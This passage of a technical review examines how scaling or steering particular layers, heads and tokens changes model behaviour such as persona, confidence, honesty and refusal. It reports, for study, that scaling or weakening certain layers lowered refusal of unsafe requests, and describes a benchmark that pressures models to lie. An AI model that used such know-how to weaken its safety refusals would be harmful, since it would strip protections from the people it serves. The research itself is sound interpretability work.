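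The plain difference at layer l includes everything that has built up in the layers below. To isolate one layer's contribution, they passed the instructed model's stream through that layer twice, the second time replacing the activations of the instruction tokens with activations from a run without the instruction. Any difference between the two outputs comes from what the layer takes from the instruction tokens.

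In all three models, Heyman and Vandeputte found layers with almost no local contribution, except on the first few tokens of the question, interleaved with much more active ones. This suggests that prompts act in more than one stage, since a single stage would produce one continuous range of local contributions. A gain on blocks 10 to 18 would probably cover layers of both kinds.

This result is evidence against treating a run of neighbouring layers as a natural unit for controlling how a model follows an instruction. It does not refute the idea of stages, because the measurement records when a layer takes information from the instruction, and a layer that takes none may still do substantial work on what earlier layers collected.

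Within each model, the pattern over depth was very similar for all three traits. This helps locate the active layers but makes selective control harder. If the same layers bring in the instruction to flatter and the instruction to be evil, a gain on those layers will probably affect both.

Local contributions helped predict where steering works. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, researchers had selected either the last layer with a high contribution or the layer just after it for single-layer steering. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.2-3B at layer 16 without an earlier sweep. Still, measuring local contributions might narrow the search before anyone tries dozens of layer ranges.

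### Boundaries in different models

Prediction neurons become common around the midpoint in all 16 models that Lad and colleagues examined, and suppression neurons dominate near the end. The order of the proposed stages seems to hold across model families, but their exact boundaries may not.

A stage defined by relative depth contains different numbers of blocks in different models. The last tenth of the stack is three or four blocks in Qwen2.5-3B and one or two in the 16-block Llama 3.2 1B, so the same gain on the final stage scales a different number of writes to the residual stream.

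Layers at the same relative depth do not always behave the same way in different models either. The density of prediction and suppression neurons is five to eight times as high in the best-performing Phi models as in GPT-2. In the prompt measurements, local contributions dip in the early-to-middle layers of the Llama models but oscillate in Qwen2.5-7B.

Further training can move the boundary between layer ranges within a single architecture. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, instructed 11 open models to answer with a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable personality and trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the trait. They scored the probes by how much the activations reduced uncertainty about the trait. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 0.93 in layers 4 to 7 to 1.04 in layers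 8 to 11. In the base version, it fell from 0.98 to 0.92 over the same layers and exceeded 1.04 only in layers 20 to 23. A "personality range" chosen from the base model's probes would start about twelve layers higher than one chosen from the tuned model's, so even two versions of one model may need separate sweeps.

### Reading a property and controlling it

Many researchers use probes to choose layers because they take little compute. A probe shows that a simple classifier can recover a property from the activations, but it cannot show whether the model uses that information.

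Probes may also fail to distinguish between layers. Ju and colleagues report scores between 1.098 and 1.100 for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from layer 12 up. The maximum score for identifying which of three equally common traits applies is ln 3, or about 1.099, so the probes had apparently reached it. These scores therefore give no reason to prefer layer 14 to layer 30. And because the prompts named the trait, a probe could succeed simply by detecting the instruction.

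Ju and colleagues then used the same probes to change the model's personality. As the model generated each token, they checked each layer in turn and moved its activations towards the target trait if the probe did not already indicate that trait. This could override a prompt that asked for a different personality, but because the method could edit every layer, its success does not show which layers were responsible.

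A small, unreviewed experiment on OLMo-3-32B, which has 64 layers, compared reading and steering at different layers. The experimenter extracted a direction for "pro-human values" from 135 pairs of more and less considerate responses. The direction separated new examples perfectly at all five tested layers (16, 24, 32, 40 and 48), but its effect when added to the residual stream varied by layer. It steered cleanly at layer 24, worked at moderate strength at layer 32 but became unstable or reversed at high strength, and did almost nothing at layers 40 and 48. Perfect probe accuracy therefore did not help in choosing a layer to steer. The experiment lacked blind human ratings of the text, and the model is much larger than those that fit on an ordinary graphics card.

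A likely explanation is that the stream is additive. What one block writes stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, so a property can remain readable long after the blocks that use it have run. Adding more of the property at that point is too late for those blocks to use it.

Arithmetic in a small model shows a similar gap. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B calculations with more than one step and used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result. The result appeared as the top token in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, at layers 16 to 27. Yet removing attention did the most harm at layer 0, where 95.7 per cent of the answers became wrong. Removal at layers 1, 5 and 7 gave error rates of 42.2, 21.1 and 24.2 per cent, and after layer 19 it had little effect. Late layers show the result most clearly, but the answer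 depends heavily on attention in early ones. (Layer 0 may not be a good place to control arithmetic either, since the deletion studies suggest that damage there breaks almost everything.)

Control also depends on the intervention used at a layer. *The Steerable Self* compares three interventions on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Activation addition adds a steering vector, which is the average difference between two sets of activations. Probe steering takes its direction from a probe, and directional ablation removes a direction from the stream. All three had the same peak layers, but only activation addition shifted behaviour reliably, raising a judge's average scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer.

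Directional ablation has an obvious limitation that might explain part of its failure. For a direction d of length 1, it replaces h with

h − ⟨h, d⟩ · d

If a neutral prompt puts little of a trait into the residual stream, there is little for ablation to remove or for a gain to amplify. Good steering results at a layer are therefore weak evidence that scaling that layer's write would also work.

Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!*, which seems to be a later account of the same project, reports that agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably to steering, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. This seems to conflict with the same summary's claim that activation addition works on all five traits. The differences between traits suggest that steering at one good "personality layer" would not control every trait equally well.

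Tests with fixed answers can overstate how well steering controls a model. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found directions in Llama 3.3 70B that could be used to detect the Big Five personality traits well. Steering along these directions reliably changed the model's choices between fixed answers, but had limited effects on open-ended text or when the prompt contained additional context.

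Causal tests are stronger evidence than probes because they change the model, but they can also mislead about where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines the common inference that a test has correctly located a fact if editing the component it identified changes that fact. A successful edit does not show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the chosen component is necessary, or that no other component would have worked better.

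If a gain on blocks 10 to 18 makes answers more honest, the obvious control is to apply the same gain to other ranges of nine consecutive blocks. A 36-block model has 27 other such ranges, and if the gain has the same effect on most of them, the effect is not specific to blocks 10 to 18.

### Compensation by later layers

Layer ranges are not separable if changing one alters what another does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observed this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts. When they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token.

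For example, suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer. When a deletion test removes that layer, a second attention layer adds 1.5 more than before, and a late MLP subtracts 0.5 less. The logit falls by only 1, so the test measures a third of the layer's direct contribution.

The effect surprised McGrath and colleagues because it also occurred in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would be an obvious explanation for why a model develops backups.

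Compensation means that later layers change what they write when a layer is deleted, whereas in ordinary redundancy other layers already supply the same information and their writes stay the same. Both make a deletion look harmless, so they can't be distinguished by the change in the output. Distinguishing them requires recording what the later layers write with and without the deleted layer.

For separability, the informative experiment changes two ranges at once. Let D(A) be the damage from deleting range A, D(B) the damage from deleting range B, and D(A, B) the damage from deleting both. If the effects are separable, then

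D(A, B) = D(A) + D(B)

If B compensates for the loss of A, deleting A does little damage only while B is intact, and deleting both can do far more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone.

The first-order formula for gains omits such interactions. They first appear in a term proportional to (g_A − 1)(g_B − 1), which is zero whenever either gain is 1. Testing one range at a time therefore cannot detect them, no matter how many prompts are used. Testing every pair takes three tests for three ranges and 630 for 36 individual blocks.

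McGrath and colleagues describe layers as loosely coupled because removing one affected only a few later layers. Many pairs of layers may therefore interact very little, which would help layer-range control. But the study looked at factual recall, and it is uncertain whether the same holds for tone or honesty.

Later layers also respond to added vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the change that steering makes to the activations with the change that a prompt makes, using an error measure on which no steering scores 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, a constant vector pushed the error above 1 at the layer where they added it, so the activations there were further from the prompted ones than without steering. In later layers the error fell below 1. In two examples steered at layer 16, the pattern of change across tokens had begun to resemble the prompt's by layer 26.

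Here the later layers seem to have removed some of the unnatural part of the edit while keeping some of its intended effect. Compensation can thus improve a steered answer as well as weaken it. In either case, the size of the edit at one layer poorly predicts what reaches the output.

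## Experiments that scale what the model already computes

A direct test of a layer-range gain would multiply the writes of blocks 10 to 18 in a frozen small model by several gains, do the same to other ranges of equal length, and compare the answers on several tasks. Tests like this are hard to find. The closest ones multiply the weights inside a range instead of its writes, most measure only refusals, and none clamps the length of a write. Most of the evidence on scaling is therefore indirect and comes from gains on single heads or tokens, gains learned in training, and an experiment that scales a stretch of text.

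### Layer ranges and refusal

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that separate malicious requests from ordinary ones in four chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-2B-it and Phi-3-mini. They put 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions into the same template, so that the last token was identical, and recorded the vector at that token after every layer. In the first layers, an ordinary and a malicious question gave vectors about as similar as two ordinary questions did. Somewhere in the middle layers, the mixed pairs became less similar than the ordinary pairs, and this gap widened and then levelled off. The base versions of three of the models, which had no safety training, showed no gap.

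A gain test started from the layers where the gap widened. Multiplying the parameters of layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of malicious questions the model tended to answer from 29 to 9.

Multiplying the weights by 1.2 has a stronger effect than applying a gain of 1.2 to the writes, because several weight matrices produce each write and each one contributes the factor. If all the matrices in a Llama block are scaled by 1.2, the value and output matrices together multiply the attention write by 1.2², or 1.44, and the three matrices of the gated MLP multiply its write by roughly 1.2³, or 1.7. Unlike a gain on the write, scaling the query and key matrices also multiplies the attention scores by 1.44, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens.

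To find the exact boundaries, Li, Yao and colleagues moved the ends of the scaled range and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. This count responded more clearly than answers to malicious questions. Scaling the range therefore also changes how often the model refuses harmless requests, which makes it hard to adjust one kind of refusal alone. They then defined the safety layers as the range whose scaling has the greatest effect. Some range will always have the greatest effect, so finding one is weak evidence that refusal depends on it in particular.

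In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the search but could not identify safety layers in any of the same four models. The drop from 29 to 9 still stands, but there is now much less reason to think that layers 7 to 12 are special. They also tested methods that select individual weights or neurons, using ten different sets of harmful prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 48 per cent of the neurons selected with at least one set were selected with all ten. That share fell to 14 per cent after they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests.

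Scaling one layer at a time gives a slightly different location for refusal. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that refusals respond most strongly to the 13th layer in Llama 3 and 3.1, and to the 18th in Qwen2.5. Weakening the 13th layer of Llama 3 sharply reduced refusals, and strengthening it sharply increased them. But that layer is either the last in the range from 7 to 12 or just outside it, depending on whether one counts from 0 or 1, and the sweep started only at layer 11. The usable range of scaling was also narrow. The scaling factors were 0.1 and 0.2, which most likely means changes of 10 and 20 per cent, and beyond 0.2 many layers began to behave abnormally.

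The most informative range test, in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), used Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that also accepts images. Without scaling, the model refused 72 per cent of unsafe inputs. Scaling the parameters of its language layers by 0.85 lowered this to 37 per cent, and scaling them by 1.2 raised it to 98 per cent. Refusal therefore rose with the scaling factor, though this is based on only three points. Amplifying layers 7 to 10 of the vision part changed little, but scaling them by 0.85 made the model refuse every input, safe or unsafe, so a high refusal rate on unsafe inputs does not by itself prove control.

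Accuracy on 100 MMLU questions stayed at 44 per cent under scaling, but this is weak evidence that scaling did no damage. MMLU contains no images, so it cannot be used to detect damage to the vision layers, and a loss of a few points could easily go undetected with only 100 questions.

The effects of scaling several ranges together may also not simply add up. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this for a different intervention, transplanting MLP weights from safety-trained models into their base versions, about four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches for the most useful block, but transplanting further blocks sometimes reduced refusals of malicious prompts.

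One experiment outside refusal has better controls. *ParamMute* (2025) suppresses the MLPs of selected layers so that a model relies less on facts memorised in training and more on a document in the prompt. For comparison, it also suppresses attention, whole layers, and MLPs in bottom, middle and randomly chosen layers. Claims about location need this kind of comparison, and suppressing the selected MLPs worked best. The benefit was small, though, as removing the suppression from the complete method raised reliance on memorised facts by only about 0.8 per cent.

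The most relevant work may be unpublished. *Known limits*, a page from a project that mostly steers a mixture-of-experts model, mentions 24 "layer-flow" experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The series closed on 6 May 2026 with a decision to keep two of its stages blocked. The page gives no gains, layer ranges or results, so it is only a lead. One category of failure is called "bias/generation decoupling", which may mean that an intervention changed next-token scores without a matching change in the generated text. Repeat experiments would need to measure both.

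### A gain for every layer and token

Gains can be much more precise when each one applies to a single place. In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues asked whether multiplication alone could switch the continuation of "Rome is in" between "Italy" and "France". Their method, activation scaling, changes an activation h at one layer and one token as follows:

h → h · (1 + β · α)

Training sets α separately for each place, while the strength β is the same everywhere. At β = 0 the model is unchanged. If α is 0.4, setting β = 1 multiplies the activation by 1.4, and setting β = −1 multiplies it by 0.6, so reversing the sign of β turns every amplification into a reduction.

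The training objective has three parts: effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality. The first requires the intended answer to win by a margin m at both β = 1 and β = −1, so its penalty for one prompt is

max(0, z⁺(wrong) − z⁺(correct) + m) + max(0, z⁻(correct) − z⁻(wrong) + m)

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits at the two strengths. Faithfulness penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. Minimality penalises the sum of the absolute values of α, which pushes most of them towards zero. Two weights determine how much faithfulness and minimality count relative to effectiveness.

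Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors on the same objective as scaling and compared the two methods in GPT2-Small over many settings of the margin and the weights. Each method produced about half of the best compromises between effectiveness and faithfulness. Scaling produced about 85 per cent of the best compromises between effectiveness and minimality, partly because minimality counts the numbers that differ noticeably from zero, and steering vectors contain far more numbers.

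On the task with false capitals, steering vectors came close to the perfect score of 0 as long as the wording stayed the same, but scaling scored −0.99 on the training prompts and −1.57 on new ones. The variant that computes each gain from the current activation scored −0.11 and −0.30, so multiplication did almost as well as addition once the gain could depend on the input. When the wording changed, both kinds of scaling did about as badly as steering vectors, or worse.

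In GPT2-XL, the learned factors multiplied the whole stream at a token rather than one block's write. For a sentence in which Anne and Tom meet and one of them receives a book, the factors strengthened activations at the correct name around layers 15 to 20 and weakened activations at the other name. A single gain for layers 15 to 20 would strengthen or weaken both, so it could not reproduce this effect.

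Gains can also work without training if they are set according to each place's effect. When Stoehr and colleagues used attribution-patching scores as the values of α, the answer flipped on an example prompt and on a second prompt about another country. Based on the first-order formula, this may work because changing each gain in proportion to its place's effect on the logit difference makes every change push in the same direction. All of these results come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and artificial tasks with one-token answers, so they show that multiplication can steer a model but not that it can control a page of text.

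### Scaling heads when a probe detects overconfidence

In a more recent experiment with a realistic kind of error, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct solve maths problems and fill in fields for its reasoning, its answer, and whether it was confident ("yes" or "no"). The model put "yes" on 97.5 per cent of the validation problems, including many it got wrong. The researchers wanted to change "yes" to "no" only on the wrong answers.

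A probe at layer 18 reads the stream after the model has written its answer and estimates the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. The intervention then scales the output z of each attention head in layers 19 to 22:

z → (1 + (g − 1) · s) · z

Each of the 128 heads has its own learned coefficient g. The factor s equals the probe's score p when p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the model runs unchanged unless the probe detects likely overconfidence. Training lowers the "yes" logit on wrong answers, preserves it on correct ones and keeps unneeded coefficients near 1. The scaling starts after the answer is complete, so it cannot affect the mathematics.

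The method, applied at the last token before the "yes" or "no", changed 82.2 per cent of the wrong confident answers and 10.8 per cent of the correct ones to "no". If 750 of 1,000 confident answers were correct, about 206 changes would be justified and 81 unjustified. Intervening at five earlier tokens instead changed fewer of both, 63.3 per cent of the wrong answers and 5.1 per cent of the correct ones. In Gemma3-4B, with 32 coefficients over four layers, intervening at the last token changed 52.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 11.6 per cent of the correct ones.

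A steering vector, added after layer 18 at the same token, changed only 0.1 per cent of the wrong answers in Qwen. This does not show that scaling works better than adding a vector, because training fitted the 128 scaling coefficients to this exact task, while the vector was a simple average difference. The vector's length was also at most 8, which may be small compared with the residual stream at that depth.

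The position of the edit mattered as much as the choice of layers. Scaling the same four layers at the first or second token after the answer did almost nothing. When Li, Zhang and colleagues also prevented those layers from attending to the model's own reasoning and answer, scaling at the same tokens changed 70.2 and 80.6 per cent of the wrong answers. The attention restriction alone changed only 1 per cent. The influence of layers 19 to 22 on expressed confidence therefore depends on the token and on what the layers can attend to, rather than being a fixed effect that a gain could turn up or down.

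### Three heads for persona and style

Some heads seem to have a steadier role. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) compared activations under prompts that did and did not ask for a persona, using six personas such as humorous, sycophantic and evil. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction separating the two conditions changed sharply at the attention sublayer of layer 20 and then stayed almost constant. The paper scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution with the direction of the layer's total attention output. Heads 3, 5 and 28 scored high for every persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding heads were 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14.

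Setting head outputs to zero (a gain of 0) confirmed that such heads matter. When the prompt asked for a persona, removing the high-scoring heads of layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn made the persona fade quickly, while removing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. The test slightly complicates the claim about three heads, since it removed heads in three layers.

For steering, Izawa and colleagues added vectors and did not change gains. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored persona and coherence from 0 to 100, and they compared how much persona each method could produce while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were as follows:

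| Where the vector was added | Persona score at acceptable coherence |
|---|---|
| The three heads in layer 20 | 60.7 |
| Those heads plus heads that write in the opposite direction | 41.1 |
| The whole attention write | 28.9 |
| The stream after the MLP | 17.8 |

Editing the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were attempts to amplify the harmful personas, where editing the stream just after attention worked better.

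Standard tests failed to detect most of the damage to the text. When Izawa and colleagues steered the whole stream, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5 per cent for all but one persona, even at strengths where the answers were already incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, did not reliably track the incoherence either. So an unchanged MMLU score is poor evidence that a range gain has left the model's writing intact.

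### One gain for every head in a range

A gain on layers 19 to 22 of Qwen3-4B would scale all 128 heads and all four MLPs by the same factor. The learned solution for overconfidence instead used separate coefficients, and at the last token only 35 of them differed from 1 by more than 0.5. A common gain would also apply whether or not the answer was wrong, so it could only lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. It is unclear how much of the selectivity comes from the probe and how much from the separate coefficients, because no experiment applied the learned coefficients without the probe.

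The persona results are consistent with this. The persona score in the table fell with each step from three heads to a larger part of the model, and a range gain would cover even more, including several layers and their MLPs. It would strengthen both the heads that write a persona and those that write against it. However, adding a vector is a different operation from scaling a write, so the table cannot settle what a gain would do. A small experiment could test this directly by scaling heads 3, 5 and 28 by 1.5 under a persona prompt, then all of layer 20, then layers 18 to 22, with a judge scoring persona and coherence each time. Under a neutral prompt, even the three heads might have little persona to amplify.

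### Gains learned during training

Some models learn to scale their own writes, but under different conditions. *From Transformer to Transponder* (2025), a preprint without peer review, trains Llama-type models of 60 to 250 million parameters with small added networks that compute gains from the current input. The gains start at 1 and stay between 0 and 2. On one text collection, perplexity fell from 26.56 to 22.50 in the smallest model and from 17.28 to 14.93 in the largest. The added networks increased the parameter count by about 1 per cent.

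The location of the gains mattered here too. Gains on each weight matrix inside attention and the MLP helped, but gains on the complete attention or MLP output did not help and sometimes made training unstable. A gain on a write scales this complete output. Input-dependent gains did much better than fixed ones, which improved only some model sizes.

None of this predicts what happens when someone imposes a gain on a finished model. During training, all the other weights adapt to the gains, so later blocks learn to use the resulting stream. Imposing a gain of 1.3 afterwards gives later blocks a stream they weren't trained on. Training also optimises the gains for text prediction, and a gain that improves prediction need not correspond to any behaviour a user would want to adjust.

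The learned gains on the attention and MLP output matrices rose with depth. That fits the growth of the residual stream, since later layers have to add larger vectors to have the same relative weight.

### An analogy from cached values

Another experiment is only analogous to weighting layers, because it scales positions in a text instead. While a model reads a conversation, it stores two vectors per token in each attention layer, a key and a value. The keys help determine how much attention each token gets, and attention then adds up the values. Multiplying the stored values of some tokens by a small number makes those tokens contribute less without changing the attention they receive.

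*Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*, a personal project page, applies this to ten open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each constructed conversation, an old rule in a user's message conflicts with the current system prompt, and the user has also mentioned a fact, such as an order number. The method suppresses everything older than the last change to the system prompt, which includes the old rule and the fact. With the system prompt's values boosted fourfold, the results were:

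| Suppression | Current rule wins | Fact no longer the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 13% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 4% |
| 0.65 | 68% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 29% |
| 0.85 | 69% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 77% |

Between the weakest and the strongest suppression, rule-following rose by 6 percentage points, while lost facts rose by 73 points. Someone who measured only rule-following would see it level off and would miss the lost facts. Without suppression, the boost had no effect, and the current rule won in 13 per cent of cases with or without it.

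A control experiment showed that recall had fallen because the suppressed stretch included the message with the fact. Marking that message as newer put it outside the stretch without changing the words or their order. Recall at the strongest setting then rose from 11 to 100 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0 to 94 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A layer range has a similar weakness, because it selects computations by depth, whatever they do. The comparison should go no further, since the conflicts were artificial and layers interact in ways that stored values may not. Narrowing the edit did not make the method work either. The edit was meant to change only attention heads in which the old text outweighed the system prompt, but in Llama-3.1-8B 96 per cent of heads met that criterion. With a stricter threshold, the edit preserved every fact, but the model still followed the old rule in 32 of 36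 cases.

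## Experiments that spread a steering vector across depth

Steering vectors allow a cleaner comparison of layer ranges than gains do, because the experimenter can hold the total strength fixed and change only how much of it each layer gets. Góral and colleagues made such a comparison for honesty. A bell-shaped schedule scored best, while spreading the strength equally across a band of layers scored worse than no steering at all. But the schedules differed in more than their shape, so the experiment does not show that the bell shape caused the improvement.

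### A bell-shaped depth schedule

For each layer, the method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between honest and dishonest prompts and takes their main axis as the direction dₗ. PCA doesn't determine the sign of dₗ, so Góral and colleagues choose the sign that gives the differences on validation pairs a positive average dot product with dₗ.

PCA usually subtracts the mean first. If it did so here, the axis would describe how the pairs differ from one another and might miss what they have in common, presumably honesty. Góral and colleagues do not state whether they subtracted the mean.

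At every layer, the method adds aₗ · dₗ to the residual stream, with

aₗ = exp(−(l − µ)² / 2σ²)

Here µ is the centre of the schedule and σ is its width. In a model with 32 layers, µ = 16 and σ = 4 give a strength of 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, 0.14 at layers 8 and 24, and close to 0 at the ends. The 32 strengths add up to about 10.

The description of the centre, µ, is inconsistent. The formula fixes µ at the middle of the stack, but the description of the tuning lists it among the values the researchers searched. If they searched µ, they fitted two numbers to the benchmark for the schedule, just as they fitted the layer and the strength for single-layer steering.

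### Honesty scores in seven models

The MASK benchmark, with over 1,500 examples, separates lying from ignorance. It uses a neutral prompt to elicit the model's belief and a second prompt to pressure the model to claim something else. An answer is honest if it matches the belief, even if the belief is wrong. The six types of pressure include requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.

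Góral and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used a quarter of MASK to choose the settings and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. Scores for four of the models were:

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
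| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the Gaussian schedule raised honesty from 20.8 to 38.0. According to the abstract, the schedule beat both alternatives in six of seven models, which would include Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The conclusion, however, reports that it beat single-layer steering in only five. Mistral is the clear exception, since steering one well-chosen layer scored almost 8 points higher than the schedule.

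The results have no error bars. If a score near 30 per cent comes from 1,500 examples, its standard error is about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.7. The 1.8-point lead in Llama 3.2 1B could therefore easily be chance, but the gain in Llama 3.1 8B is too large to be chance. Tuning on a quarter of the test data cannot explain that gain either, because inflating the score on that quarter by 4 points would raise the overall score by only 1.

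Single-layer steering lowered the honesty scores of the two larger Qwen models, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength. A strength close to zero would have left the scores near their unsteered values of 27.0 and 23.4. Either the search left out such weak settings, or the chosen settings did well on the validation examples and badly on the rest. In both cases the baseline was weaker than it needed to be, which makes the Gaussian schedule look better by comparison.

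### Four ways to spend the same budget

Góral and colleagues fixed the total steering strength for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and distributed it across the layers in four ways. Three of these were a uniform schedule, a random schedule and an even band. The uniform schedule gave every layer the same share, and the random one divided the total at random. The even band gave equal shares to neighbouring layers around the best single layer and nothing to the rest.

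| Schedule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.8 | 27.0 |
| Even band | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Uniform | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| Random | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Gaussian | 38.0 | 33.9 |

Góral and colleagues conclude that the schedule's shape is decisive. In Llama, the differences between schedules are certainly too large to be due to chance. In Qwen, the Gaussian schedule led the uniform one by 2.7 points, about one and a half standard errors, so that result is much less certain.

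A bigger problem is that the band and the Gaussian had different centres. The band was centred on the best layer for single-layer steering, which in Llama was layer 10. The Gaussian had its own centre, µ, which would be layer 16 if it was the middle of the stack. Comparing 11.9 with 38.0 therefore mixes the effect of location with the effect of shape. In Qwen, steering the band's central layer alone already lowered honesty to 24.4, so the band's score of 23.9 is unsurprising and may not be evidence about bands in general.

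The total strength may also have suited some schedules better than others. It probably came from the tuned Gaussian, in which case it was not chosen to suit the other schedules. The best strength for layer 10 of Llama on its own was 2. If a total of 10 were spread evenly over a band of five layers, each layer would get that full strength, and the model would probably be badly oversteered. Góral and colleagues give neither σ nor the width of the band, so it is unclear whether this happened.

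"The same total" could mean the same sum of strengths or the same sum of squared strengths, and the two give different schedules. In the example with σ = 4, a uniform schedule with the same sum as the Gaussian has a sum of squares of 3.1, compared with 7.1 for the Gaussian.

The stream grows with depth, so a vector added at the same strength also disturbs later layers less. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets each strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, so 0.3 is the same relative change at every layer. By that measure, a band around layer 10 was probably a stronger intervention than an equal band around layer 16.

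A fairer test would give the band and the Gaussian the same centre and spread, and tune the total strength separately for each. A band of 14 layers matches a Gaussian with σ = 4, because both have a standard deviation of about 4 layers. *Steering by Influence* (2026) suggests comparing methods at matched perplexity, which would show how much each shape increases honesty for the same damage to the text. The paper's own method steers with equal strength at every layer except the first and last, and the paper presents stronger steering in the middle layers as a hypothesis.

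### What a higher honesty score can mean

Góral and colleagues report no measure of coherence or general ability in the main text or the appendix. They used gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to judge all the answers. They ran it at a temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same answer differently on different runs.

Incoherent text probably would not raise the score, because an honest answer has to contain a recognisable statement that matches the belief. The jump to 38.0 is therefore weak evidence that many answers stayed readable. The fall to 11.9 is harder to interpret, because the band may have made Llama lie more, or it may have broken so much of the text that the judge found fewer statements of any kind. Separate counts of lies and unusable answers would distinguish these explanations.

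Steering could also raise honesty by moving the stated belief towards the claim made under pressure, if the vectors were active during the neutral prompt. The description of the experiment does not specify whether they were.

Other work supports the idea that added vectors can raise MASK scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that three steering methods raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent. That model is far larger, and the experiment did not compare depth schedules. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post about the same result, warns that naive steering harms coherence and capabilities.

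The post also cites two evaluations in which prompting and fine-tuning beat steering. Góral and colleagues got the opposite result for fine-tuning. They trained a small set of added weights towards the same honest activations, which made both models more honest than they were without steering, but less honest than the Gaussian schedule did. They tested only one kind of fine-tuning on one benchmark, so we can't conclude from this comparison which approach is better.

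*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the layers where steering works vary greatly from concept to concept, and that testing a method at one fixed layer can make it look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists at another layer. A centre that works well for honesty may not suit another property, so a schedule tuned on MASK would need retuning for humour, for example.

### Neighbouring layers push in similar directions

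Oversteering is a plausible explanation for the band's failure, given evidence from other behaviours. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes-or-no questions about six traits. In one test, they ranked layers by how well steering each one alone worked on average, then steered the top one, two or three at once, each at full strength.

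For the trait "desire to create allies" in Llama, the probability of the target answer was 81.2 per cent without steering. Steering one layer raised it to 90.3 per cent, but it was 89.2 per cent with two layers and 80.6 per cent with three. Steering three layers did worse than no steering for three of the six traits. Layers that work well alone can therefore give worse results than no steering when combined, even if the experimenter chose them using the correct answers.

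The written explanations also deteriorated for the same trait and model. Their perplexity rose by about 180 with three layers and by more than 800 with four. This combination accounted for 915 of the 942 cases of such severe damage.

Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the layers where steering had an effect lay in a narrow middle band and had similar steering vectors. The average cosine between two of these vectors was 0.65 in Llama, and it reached 0.92 for adjacent layers. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some similarity is expected, because the difference between two prompts at any layer includes the differences built up in earlier layers.

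Similar vectors add up to a long one. For K vectors of length 1, with a cosine of c between every pair, the sum has length

√(K + K(K − 1)c)

Five unit vectors add up to a length of 2.2 if they are perpendicular, but 4.2 if each pair has a cosine of 0.65. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried a strength of 1/√K at each of K layers. This would keep the total length at 1 if the vectors were perpendicular, but with a cosine of 0.65 the five vectors add up to 1.9. The calculation leaves out any changes that the blocks in between make to the vectors.

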